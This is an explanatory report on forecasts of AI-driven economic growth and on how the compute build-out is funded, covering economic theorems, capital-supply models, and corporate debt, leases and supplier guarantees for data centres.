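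The bettors compare each quarter with the highest GDP per person reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. They use official figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and will divide by the number of humans even if statisticians start counting AI systems as part of the population. The bet ends as soon as a quarter qualifies. All stakes rise with consumer prices, and if MacAskill wins, the money goes to charity.

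At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side expects to gain money if its probability of winning is above 20 percent, and the other side expects to gain if it is below. Neither side necessarily believes the probability is 20 percent. The fast-growth side would win when most people were much richer and an extra $40,000 mattered less, so its members may think the probability is well above 20 percent.

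The threshold is high enough that Moll and Ho would still win the bet if income per person grew by 12 percent a year from 2028 to 2033 and nearly doubled. The extreme scenario would pass the threshold around the start of 2030. Its 15.4 percent is a logarithmic change, equal to an ordinary increase of 16.6 percent, and adjusting for population growth would lower it only slightly. The substantial scenario would fall far short. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

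### What economists expect

Most economists expect much slower growth than the rates debated in the bet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

The median economist expects US GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year in both 2030 and 2050. In their full paper on the survey, Karger and colleagues report the same median for the other groups. Forecasts from government agencies and private companies are typically 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run, so respondents expect a small effect from AI.

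The economists surveyed expect AI to keep improving. They gave a 47 percent chance to moderate progress by 2030, with AI able to do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. They gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

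Even if progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives the 2030 figure as 3.3 percent. Karger and colleagues put the forecast for experts in general at around 4 percent. The economists are much less certain about this scenario, and their 80 percent range for 2050 runs from 1 to 7 percent, well below double digits.

Growth of 3.5 percent would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5 percent. But 3.5 percent is slower than growth in Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, where AI takes part in only 12 percent of work. The economists cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political conflict to explain their forecasts. Several noted that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit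 growth.

Slow adoption is a good explanation for 3.3 percent growth in 2030, but a less convincing one for 3.5 percent in 2050, when companies would have had 20 years to use machines that can do most work as cheaply as people. Growth could still be that low by then if people still did important tasks, if regulation or conflict held the economy back, or if a faster surge had already ended. The economists may also have relied too heavily on history when forecasting the effects of such a large change. The survey can't establish which of these explanations apply, and it closed before most of the AI progress of 2026.

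Karger and colleagues find that respondents disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. More evidence of AI progress may therefore do little to bring the forecasts together. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) similarly suggests that the two groups still disagree, even when they have an incentive to find common ground, because they start from different beliefs about the world.

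### The forecasts together

Some forecasts in the table give a growth rate, some give the part of TFP growth that comes from AI, and some give the level of output compared with an earlier trend or a path without AI. The row for Jones and Tonetti uses a figure that Coey quotes from their paper.

| Forecast | Horizon | Main assumption | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 10 years | AI profitable in about 5% of tasks | TFP growth +0.07 points a year |
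| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 10 years | AI profitable in 30% of tasks | TFP growth +0.68 points a year |
| Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 2035 | Modest productivity gains | GDP 1.5% higher |
| OECD (2025) | 10 years | Countries with high exposure to AI | Labour productivity growth +0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti (2026) | 2040 | Automation keeps its historical pace | Output 4% higher |
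| Forecasting Research Institute, economists | 2030 and 2050 | Their own expectations of AI progress | GDP growth 2.5% a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists | 2050 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | GDP growth 3.5% a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2030 | AI used in 4% of work | GDP 1.6% higher, growth 2.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 2030 | AI used in 12% of work | GDP 8.3% higher, growth 5.4% |
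| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2030 | AI used in 30% of work | GDP 32.4% higher, growth 15.4% |
| Moll and Imas | 10–15 years | Large AI advances, slow economic effects | GDP growth 4–5% a year as a baseline |
| *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* | End of 2033 | Odds of four to one | Break-even at a 20% chance of 15% growth in a year |
| Potlogea and Ho, GATE | When AI does 30% of tasks | Investment follows an optimal plan | GDP growth can exceed 20% a year |
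| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Coming decade | AI far beyond human ability | GDP growth of 30% a year or more |

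## When it does not matter who pays for compute

The faster forecasts require far more investment than rich countries make today. In the extreme scenario, investors would have to put roughly half of US GDP a year into additional capital, much of it compute. Companies could raise the money by borrowing or selling shares, and governments could pay for part of it with taxes or public debt. The savings could come from Americans or foreigners.

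Funding irrelevance means that none of these choices changes how much compute companies build or how much the economy produces with it. Economists have a separate theorem for each choice, and each theorem holds under different conditions.

### Borrowing or selling shares

Lenders usually accept a lower return than shareholders do, because a company has to pay its interest before its owners get anything. Even so, Modigliani and Miller (1958) proved in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* that in a perfect market, borrowing to pay for a data centre is no cheaper than selling shares.

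Their proof compares two companies whose assets earn the same uncertain profit. Company A is funded only by shares, while Company B also has debt, and B's shares and debt together cost more than A's shares. An investor who owns 1 percent of B's shares can sell them, personally borrow an amount equal to 1 percent of B's debt, and spend the total on shares in A. Because A is cheaper, the money buys more than 1 percent of it. After paying interest on the loan, the investor has a higher income than before at the same risk. Investors would keep making this trade until the two companies were worth the same. If B were the cheaper company, A's shareholders could gain by switching to a mixture of B's shares and bonds.

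A company's total value is therefore its expected profit divided by k, the return that investors require from assets of that kind, and k does not depend on how much the company borrows. Debt makes the shares riskier, so shareholders ask for more:

return on shares = k + (k − i) × D/S

Here i is the interest rate, D the value of the debt and S the value of the shares. The higher return on shares exactly offsets the saving from cheap loans.

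A company should therefore invest in a project only if the project earns at least k, however the company raises the money. In Modigliani and Miller's example, k is 10 percent. A company with no debt expects to earn $1,000 a year, so it is worth $10,000. It borrows $100 at 4 percent interest for a project that earns 8 percent. Its expected income rises to $1,008 and its value to $10,080, but $100 of that value belongs to the lenders. The shareholders are left with $9,980, $20 less than before.

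The proof assumes that individuals can borrow on the same terms as companies and that there are no taxes. The second assumption does not hold in practice, since companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profits. Modigliani and Miller also expect companies with heavy debts to sell at a slight discount, because bankruptcy is costly. The University of Delaware's *Modigliani and Miller Proposition* adds the condition that the company's investment plan stays the same however it is financed. This condition fails if a lender forbids an AI company to start an expensive training run.

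Modigliani and Miller tested the theorem on 43 electric utilities and 42 oil companies. In both industries, a company financed half by debt had a cost of capital about 0.3 percentage points higher than one with no debt, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. These were established businesses with steady profits, so the result is weaker evidence about a young AI company that is still losing money.

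### Taxes or public borrowing

A government that spends $100 billion on data centres can raise taxes now, or it can borrow and raise them later. *The Ricardian Approach to Budget Deficits* (Barro, 1988) sets out the argument that this choice makes no difference, an idea economists call Ricardian equivalence, after David Ricardo.

If the government borrows $100 billion at 5 percent interest instead of raising it in tax, and never repays the loan, taxes have to rise by $5 billion a year forever. Households can save the $100 billion they would have paid in tax and earn $5 billion a year on it, which is exactly enough to pay the future taxes. Household saving rises by as much as government saving falls, so national saving does not change. Interest rates, private investment and borrowing from abroad stay the same too.

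The theorem covers only the timing of taxes, because Barro holds the path of government spending fixed. A decision to build public data centres can still affect the economy.

Barro (1974), in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?*, showed that it does not matter whether people die before the taxes arrive, as long as gifts and bequests link each generation to the next. Parents who had already chosen how much to leave their children will leave enough extra to cover the new taxes.

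Some people have no children, but in Barro's later estimates this has only a small effect on total consumption. A childless person with 30 years to live would spend 1.4 to 2.1 cents more a year for each dollar the government borrowed instead of taxing. Families with more children than average would spend less, so total consumption would rise by 0.3 to 0.9 cents. At that rate, $1 trillion of public borrowing for compute would raise consumption by $3 billion to $9 billion a year.

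Ricardian equivalence may be least reliable in the kind of economy that the fast-growth models describe. Barro's argument requires that most parents want to give their children something. Parents who expect their children to be ten times richer than they are might prefer to take money from them, and public debt allows this by leaving the children to pay the taxes. Unless children already supported their parents, government borrowing would then raise consumption and leave less saving for compute.

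Other departures from the theorem can lead people to save more or less than it predicts. If people do not know who will pay the future taxes, they may save more than the whole tax cut as a precaution. If the future tax is a share of income, it takes less from people whose incomes turn out low, and this insurance lets them save less. For households that want to borrow but cannot get a loan, a tax cut today works like a loan from the government.

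Income taxes also affect how much people work, so their timing matters. Barro argues that governments should borrow when their spending is unusually high, as in a war, to keep tax rates steady. The same argument would apply to a few years of heavy public spending on compute, because a sharp temporary tax increase would discourage work during those years.

Barro considers the theorem a useful first approximation. He disputes the standard view that public borrowing reduces national saving and raises interest rates.

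### Domestic or foreign saving

In 1930 the American economist Irving Fisher showed that a person who can borrow and lend at the same interest rate can decide what to invest in separately from when to consume. The person should take up every project that earns more than the interest rate, then borrow or lend to spread consumption over time as they like. An impatient person and a patient one with the same opportunities would therefore make the same investments.

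The same reasoning applies to a country that can borrow from the rest of the world. Companies invest until

what the last unit of capital adds to output − depreciation = world interest rate

Neither the return on a data centre nor the world return depends on how much the country's own residents save. If the world return is 6.5 percent, companies will build a data centre that earns 9 percent after depreciation but not one that earns 5 percent. When companies invest more than residents save, foreigners supply the difference.

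This requires investors to be able to move money freely and to expect the same treatment abroad as at home. The country also has to be small. The University of Toronto's *Saving and Investment in a Small Country* defines a small country as one with no significant effect on world saving, world investment or the world interest rate.

Economists disagree about how freely savings cross borders. Martin Feldstein and Charles Horioka found in 1980 that countries that save more also invest more at home, which suggests that most savings stay in their home country. Obstfeld (1985) replied in *Capital Mobility in the World Economy* that much of the evidence is ambiguous and consistent with high and increasing mobility. A productivity boom, for example, could raise both saving and investment in a country even if money moved freely.

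### Who owns the compute

All three theorems assume that a change of funder affects neither the cost of capital (the return a project must earn to be worth undertaking) nor how the owner uses the compute. The same data centres then do the same work, so output does not change.

Public ownership can change what compute is used for. A private owner sells computing time to whoever pays most, while a government might reserve its chips for weather forecasting, defence or university research. These uses may be more or less valuable to society, but because they are different projects, funding irrelevance does not imply that they would produce the same GDP.

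Modigliani and Miller explain why it matters less who a company's private shareholders are. The company's managers can ask whether a project will raise the market value of its shares. A shareholder who dislikes the project can sell and still profit from the higher price. Citizens cannot sell their part of a public data centre, so a government has no share price to guide it and has to settle disagreements politically.

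A government can also fund compute without owning it. If it lends to private companies at the market rate, their investment decisions should stay the same. If it lends below the market rate for each new data centre, it lowers their cost of capital, and they will build more. The extra building comes from the subsidy, so a private donor who offered the same discount would have the same effect.

### How much capital comes forward

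Irrelevance at its strongest means that savers will supply any amount of capital without asking for a higher return. Korinek and colleagues describe the supply of capital in their scenarios with the equation

Δln K = ε Δln r

Δln means the proportional difference from the no-AI path. K is the capital stock, and r is the rental rate, which is what a company pays each year to use a dollar's worth of capital. Without AI, the rental rate is 11.5 cents, of which 5 cents covers depreciation and 6.5 cents is the owner's net return. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the capital stock rises when the rental rate rises by 1 percent.

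If ε is zero, AI leads to no extra capital. As ε goes to infinity, any amount of capital becomes available at an unchanged return, as it is for a small country in world markets. Korinek and colleagues ran their scenarios at four values of ε. Apart from the net return and the labour share, the figures below are percentage differences from the no-AI path in 2030.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 6 | ε = ∞ |
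|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extreme scenario** | | | | |
| GDP | 21.3 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| Capital stock | 33.5 | 56.3 | 67.1 | 82.2 |
| Average wage | −9.2 | 9.7 | 18.3 | 30.1 |
| Net return to capital, percent a year | 10.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Labour share, percent of income | 41.2 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 49.1 |
| **Substantial scenario** | | | | |
| GDP | 6.4 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Capital stock | 9.3 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 18.2 |
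| Average wage | −1.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

AI's abilities and the share of work in which companies use it are the same in every column. Even so, between the lowest elasticity and the highest, the gain in GDP doubles in the extreme scenario and rises by a little over half in the substantial scenario.

Wages depend on the supply of capital even more than GDP does. Workers and owners of capital divide the whole productivity gain between them, and to a first approximation

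0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rental rate = rise in TFP

The weights are the labour and capital shares. In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by about 3 percent. If the rental rate does not change, workers receive the entire gain and wages rise by 5.5 percent. At ε = 3, the rental rate rises by 4.6 percent and capital owners receive more than half of the gain, so wages rise by only about 2 percent. If capital is scarce enough, capital owners receive more than the entire gain and wages fall. This happens in the substantial scenario if ε is below about 1.3, according to Korinek and colleagues' approximate formula.

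Korinek and colleagues use ε = 3 in their main results. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) uses a supply schedule equivalent to a long-run ε of about 6. Moll and colleagues call this figure conservative, because much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply, and their model economy takes decades to adjust fully. Korinek and colleagues therefore halved it, but they went no lower because they expect companies to finance much of the new compute on world markets. The choice is a judgement, and nobody has measured ε for an AI boom. At ε = 3, a rise of one percentage point in the net return increases the capital stock by about 26 percent.

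Moll and colleagues also explain why even patient savers might ask for more. In a textbook model with a single household that lives forever, the household keeps saving as long as the return exceeds its impatience, so in the long run capital is available at a fixed price. In their model families sometimes lose their fortunes and have to start again from nothing. The remaining savers have to build up wealth faster to make up for these losses, and they do so only if the return is higher. In an economy without long-run growth, this gives

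net return − impatience = p × θ × capital share

Here p is the rate at which families lose their wealth, θ measures how reluctant people are to postpone consumption, and the capital share is net of depreciation. Automation raises the capital share, so it raises the return permanently.

Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though the interest rate on US government bonds has fallen. That fits a rising supply curve, but companies' growing market power could also have raised returns.

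### GDP is not the income of residents

Even if the source of funding has no effect on GDP, it affects who receives the income. GDP includes profits that go to foreign owners, while national income counts only what residents earn, after depreciation.

The extreme scenario with an infinite ε shows how large the gap can be. Korinek and colleagues do not report national income, so the estimates here are calculated from their figures. Without AI, the capital stock would be worth 3.5 years of GDP. In this scenario it is 82.2 percent larger, so the added capital is worth about 2.9 years of no-AI GDP. At a rental rate of 11.5 percent, that capital earns 33 percent of no-AI GDP each year, of which 14 points go to replacing worn-out equipment and 19 points are net profit.

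| Percent of no-AI GDP | Foreigners own the added capital | Residents own the added capital |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in GDP | 43 | 43 |
| Depreciation of the added capital | −14 | −14 |
| Net profit paid to foreigners | −19 | 0 |
| Increase in national income | 10 | 29 |

The country's output is the same in both cases, but residents gain almost three times as much if they own the machines.

Residents also have to pay for the capital, and 2.9 years of GDP is a huge sum to save. If they consumed less in order to buy it, the additional 19 points would be the return on their saving. If they sold foreign investments to buy it, they would lose a similar income from abroad, and national income would again rise by only about 10 percent of no-AI GDP. In this calculation, AI itself adds about 10 percent of no-AI GDP to national income whoever funds the capital, and the rest is the normal return on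 additional saving.

Nearly all of the 10 percent goes to workers. Labour income rises from 60 to about 70 percent of no-AI GDP, while residents' existing capital earns the same return as before. This result depends on competition keeping the return on AI capital at the ordinary level. If a few foreign companies owned the best models and could charge well above their costs, more of the gain would go abroad.

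### The world has to pay for its own machines

A small country can borrow whatever it needs, but other countries have to save what it borrows. Macmillan's *Saving and Investment in a Small Open Economy*, from an economics textbook, notes that "Barring interplanetary trade, the world economy is a closed economy." So world investment has to equal world saving, and every data centre uses output that people could otherwise have consumed.

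The case of infinite ε cannot describe the whole world, because investment would leave hardly anything to consume, even after counting AI's addition to output. To install additional capital worth 2.9 years of GDP between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, investors would have to spend about 80 percent of no-AI GDP each year. Ordinary investment in the same model already takes about 24 percent, since the existing capital wears out by 5 percent a year and grows by 2 percent. Together, the two exceed no-AI GDP.

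The United States is too large to avoid this limit by borrowing from abroad. It produces about a quarter of the world's output, so an American boom on that scale would need about a fifth of world output every year. The whole world saves only about a quarter of its output, so American companies would be bidding for most of the world's savings, and savers would demand higher returns.

The Ramsey rule, which the mathematician Frank Ramsey derived in 1928, gives an idea of how far:

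r = ρ + θg

In this equation r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. ρ measures how much people prefer having things now to having them later. They also expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will mean less to them, and θ measures how quickly its value falls as they get richer. At θ = 1, someone who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from another dollar. People will give up consumption today only if the interest rate makes up for both effects. The table sets ρ at 1 percent.

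| Growth of consumption | Interest rate, θ = 1 | Interest rate, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 15% | 16% | 31% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

If one small country grows by 15 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 2 percent, its companies can still borrow at about 3 percent. They would have to pay 16 percent if the whole world grew by 15 percent a year.

Korinek and colleagues do not link the return to capital to growth. GDP grows by 15.4 percent in their extreme scenario, but the net return to capital is only 8.3 percent, and even at ε = 1 it is 10.3 percent. They acknowledge that including the link could raise the return substantially, and plan to include it in a later version. A net return of 16 percent would put the rental rate at 21 percent, almost twice its no-AI level. Companies would install much less capital at that price, so growth would be slower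 and the interest rate would settle below 16 percent.

The rule is a weaker constraint on a short boom. It depends on consumption, which can grow more slowly than GDP while a large share of output goes into machines. It also depends on what savers expect, so a surge that nobody foresaw would not have raised interest rates in advance.

A high interest rate does not overturn the theorems about the form of funding. Companies could still be indifferent between debt and shares when savers ask for 16 percent, and taxpayers between taxes now and taxes later. But a closed world economy cannot supply unlimited capital at an unchanged price.

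### Does fast growth make the first funder unimportant?

Once machines do most of the work, their output can pay for more machines. If the capital stock grows by 30 percent a year, it is nearly 14 times as large after ten years. The original funding then accounts for only 7 percent of the stock, and later output has paid for the rest. At 2 percent growth, the original funding would still account for 82 percent.

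The size of the first investment also matters less when growth is fast. An economy that starts with half as much compute lags by one doubling time, which is 2.6 years at 30 percent growth and 35 years at 2 percent. If growth keeps accelerating, the lag is the length of the first doubling, which is the slowest. The difference in output between the two economies widens over time.

Who funds the first machines can have a large and lasting effect on who is rich, even if it matters little for GDP. An investor who buys a tenth of the first machines and reinvests at the same rate as everyone else still owns a tenth when there are 14 times as many.

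Growth can depend on the first funder too, if owners differ in how much they reinvest. Take an economy where capital earns 30 percent a year after depreciation and nobody else will lend. If the owners reinvest everything, the capital stock is nearly 14 times as large after ten years. If they consume half of their profits, it is only four times as large. More generally, saving has to be high enough for capital to keep up with improving technology, or the shortage of capital limits growth. Trammell and Korinek call this the "sufficient saving" condition.

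Outside savers can remove this problem. If they can earn 6.5 percent elsewhere, they will fund machines that earn 30 percent, whatever the original owners do with their profits. The world as a whole has no outside savers, so how fast its economy grows depends partly on what the machines' owners do with their profits.

Owners also cannot reinvest profits until their machines earn more than they cost to replace. If AI capital loses 30 percent of its value each year, it has to bring in more than 30 cents a year for every dollar invested, after electricity and other running costs. Until then, the build-out continues only as long as outside investors fund it.

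## When the source of funding does matter

The irrelevance theorems assume that the return investors require does not depend on who they are or what kind of claim they hold. That assumption can fail for compute, because AI may change how much of its income a society saves, and lenders may refuse to lend a young company money for chips unless a richer company guarantees the loan.

### A boom that helps to fund itself

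The production side of Caballero's model appeared earlier. Its funding side has two groups of people. Workers spend all their wages. Capitalists own all the capital, and they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. When AI takes over work, income moves from workers to capitalists, so total saving rises and savers accept a lower return. In the long run they require

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

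W is capitalists' wealth and ρ is their impatience. In this model, θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake.

A lower required return makes future profits worth more today. An asset that earns $10 a year forever is worth $100 if investors require a 10 percent return and $200 if they require 5 percent. Higher valuations encourage companies to build more machines, which moves more income to capitalists and lowers the required return again.

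Because of this loop, the same economy can settle at either of two levels of capital. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Impatience is 10 percent, depreciation is 5 percent, θ is 0.25 and α is 0.3. Companies can start to use AI workers when the capital stock reaches 1, and AI reaches its capacity limit when the stock reaches 4.

| Capital stock | What capital earns | What it must earn to satisfy savers and cover depreciation |
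|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| 1 | 12% | 13% |
| 1.7 | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 10% |
| 4.7 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

At the low steady state, 0.87, nobody builds AI workers because the first ones would earn 12 percent and savers want 13 percent. The technology is the same at the high steady state, 4.7, but savers there are rich enough to accept 4.6 percent after depreciation instead of 8.2 percent. The return on AI workers also equals the return savers require at 1.7, but that equilibrium is unstable. If workers owned the machines and spent everything they earned, the required return would not fall and the high state would not exist.

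A rise in share prices can move an economy from the low state to the high one. Tobin's q is the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. When q is 1.3, a data centre that costs $1 billion to build adds $1.3 billion to its owner's market value. In Caballero's model, q jumps when investors come to expect the high state, before companies have built any new capital, and companies respond by investing. As AI spreads and capitalists grow richer, the interest rate falls. The low rates that investors expected then justify the prices they paid at the start.

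This works only if adjustment costs, the extra costs of building quickly, are moderate. If they were very low, companies would build so fast that q could not stay above its normal level. If they were very high, even a large rise in q would lead to little building.

Interest rates stay high for much of the boom. During the transition, the required return is

R = ρ + growth of consumption − θ × consumption

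Investment takes up much of output at first, so consumption lags behind and then grows quickly. Under the Ramsey rule, this fast growth keeps the required return high. The wealth effect outweighs the effect of consumption growth only near the end. The model is therefore compatible with high interest rates today, which makes it hard to test before the boom is well advanced.

If investors lose confidence partway through, q drops, companies stop replacing worn-out machines and the economy slides back to the low state. Pessimism can cause this even if the technology doesn't change, because the fall in investment produces the outcome investors feared. Caballero concludes that high AI valuations are fragile but need not be a bubble in the usual sense.

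Anything that adds to the required return can remove the high state. Caballero mentions higher borrowing costs for AI companies, faster obsolescence and government deficits, which absorb saving. In the illustration, an increase of just over two percentage points in that return is enough to do so. But if AI is productive enough, the low state disappears and the outcome no longer depends on confidence.

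Caballero offers this as a possibility and does not claim that today's prices fit it. The effect on the required return could also be the opposite, as it is in Moll and colleagues' model.

### From cash flow to debt

Nobody defaults in Caballero's model. Default also hardly mattered to the real build-out for years, because the largest cloud companies paid for their data centres out of profits. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that investment has become too large for profits to cover. It finds that private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, have increased their outstanding loans to AI companies from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8 percent of all private credit lending. The bulletin projects that these loans will reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

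In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the business school, estimates how the debt is distributed.

| Type of debt | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Bonds of the largest cloud companies | $520 billion |
| Loans to particular projects and data centres | $250 billion |
| Private credit | $200 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion |
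| Loans to specialist computing companies, secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion |

Debt raises the cost of capital when default destroys value, for example if chips sit idle during a legal dispute or are sold in a hurry at a low price. Very profitable companies owe about half of the debt in the table and are unlikely to face these costs, which matter more for the other borrowers.

Private credit funds charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charge other borrowers. Yet AI companies' share prices imply exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. But lenders and shareholders could both be right. A lender earns the same interest however well the company does, so a company with a modest chance of enormous profits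 can have a very high share price and still be an average credit risk.

### Chips that age faster than the loans

Most of the cost of an AI data centre is equipment that soon becomes outdated. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is computing hardware. Hepp writes that faster chips replace older ones every two or three years, and that nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth.

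Suppose a lender pays the full price of $100 million of chips and the borrower repays $20 million a year. After two years the borrower still owes $60 million, but the chips are worth $49 million if they lose 30 percent of their value each year, or $25 million if they lose 50 percent. A careful lender would ask for a larger down payment, faster repayment or a guarantee from someone else. A company that could offer none of these would build less than a company with enough cash of its own.

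Faster obsolescence also reduces building when no one borrows. At a net return of 6.5 percent, chips that lose 30 percent of their value a year must earn 36.5 cents a year for each dollar invested, after running costs. If they lose 50 percent, they must earn 56.5 cents, about 55 percent more. An extra percentage point of interest raises the 36.5 cents by less than 3 percent. The lifetime of chips therefore affects how much compute is worth building far more than small differences in interest rates do.

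### Leases and guarantees

Companies can also obtain compute without owning it or borrowing to buy it. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta did this for Hyperion, a data centre project costing about $30 billion. Meta sold 80 percent of it to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, or 90 percent of the cost. The lenders will rely on Meta's rent for repayment until 2049. Meta rents for only four years at a time, but if it leaves and the data centre sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference.

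Meta is certain to owe either the future rent or the guarantee, yet US accounting rules let it leave both off its balance sheet. The joint venture pays 6.58 percent interest, which Van Nieuwerburgh thinks is at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds. Over the life of the debt, the extra interest comes to more than $5 billion, which Meta pays through higher rent.

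If investors treated the lease like debt, Meta would gain little by paying extra for it. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta gains because shareholders value it as a software company rather than an owner of infrastructure, and keeping the debt off its balance sheet protects that valuation. If so, the accounting affects Meta's value even though it does not change the data centre. It affects how much Meta builds only if Meta would have built less to avoid reporting the debt.

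Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that such commitments have grown faster than debt at seven large companies. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, found from the companies' filings that most of the $3 trillion consists of their own leases and orders, and that guarantees for other companies make up about 4 percent, so it would be misleading to call the total hidden borrowing. The total is also a maximum, and payments due later are not discounted. For example, a trillion dollars of rent spread evenly over 15 years is worth about $650 billion today at 6 percent interest.

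Even so, commitments can work much like credit. Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), describes a loop in which long contracts raise the value of the companies that hold them, which lets them borrow more to pay for more data centres. If investors begin to doubt that customers will honour the contracts, the companies' values fall, they borrow less and they struggle to replace loans that come due. Investment also depends on confidence in Caballero's loop, but that loop works through saving across the whole economy rather than through what individual companies can borrow.

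### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some of the contracts are between companies that also invest in or guarantee one another. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese news account of the US Federal Reserve's November stability report, describes chipmakers that guarantee the resale value of chips used as collateral and often also buy shares in the borrower. Hepp cites a $6.3 billion deal from 2025 in which Nvidia agreed to buy, until early 2032, any computing capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave could not sell.

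A supplier may fund a customer that outside lenders would refuse, because the supplier has less to lose. Suppose a chipmaker sells chips for $10 billion that cost $4 billion to make. An outside lender who paid for them would risk $10 billion. A chipmaker that accepted shares in the customer instead of cash would risk only the $4 billion, unless it was giving up a sale to another buyer at the full price. Circular financing can therefore increase how much compute companies build.

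The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that funding from suppliers also makes demand harder to judge. A sale funded by the supplier is weaker evidence that people want AI than a sale to a customer spending its own revenue. A supplier's guarantee is also weakest when lenders need it most, because a slump in AI would hurt both the supplier and the customer.

### How Anthropic raised nearly $50 billion

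The best evidence against a funding limit comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI traces nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan.

About $15.2 billion of the funding pays for five data centres. Their owners will rent them to the cloud company Fluidstack, which will provide the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying. The other $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which makes the chips, guarantees most of that debt.

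| Part of the chip debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Epoch AI concludes that funding is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading AI companies. Investors lent $4.5 billion backed only by Anthropic's payments and the chips. The guarantee also has a fairly small effect on cost. Repaying a five-year loan in equal yearly instalments costs about 8 percent more at 8.5 percent interest than at 5.75 percent, and part of that difference is because B is repaid last.

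But the unsupported part is only 9 percent of the total. The case cannot show whether investors would have lent the other $45 billion at any interest rate without support from Google and Broadcom. It is better evidence that a young company can borrow heavily when its suppliers take on much of the risk. This kind of borrowing can continue only while those suppliers can afford more guarantees.

Epoch AI treats the case as a test of whether investors will lend against future growth, because much of the debt was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped. However, Chicago Booth dates the chip deal, by far the largest part of the debt, to June 2026, and by Epoch AI's figures annualised revenue had already passed $47 billion by May. Anthropic is also one of the most successful AI companies, so less successful ones may face a funding limit that it did not.

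### Borrowing in late 2026

By autumn 2026, even the richest companies needed outside money. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, reports that Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the third quarter, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Around the start of November, four companies raised $50 billion and €15 billion in about a week. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together disclosed plans to raise more than $131 billion through loans and new shares, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). That total includes an $80 billion credit line for Amazon, which becomes debt only if Amazon draws on it.

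Lenders have absorbed this borrowing fairly easily. In 樊's account, AI-related debt issues passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. AI's share of new bonds from financially strong companies outside finance rose from under 6 percent to about 31 percent. Yet the extra interest these companies pay compared with the government had barely changed and remained below its long-run median.

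That measure leaves out any rise in the interest rate that governments pay, and US government bond yields had risen markedly. *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (金融界, 2026) reports that cloud companies and data centre developers accounted for about a third of the year's increase in bond issues worldwide, and that their borrowing rose by twice as much as governments' did. AI may therefore be raising the cost of capital for everyone, though these figures cannot separate its effect from that of budget deficits or inflation.

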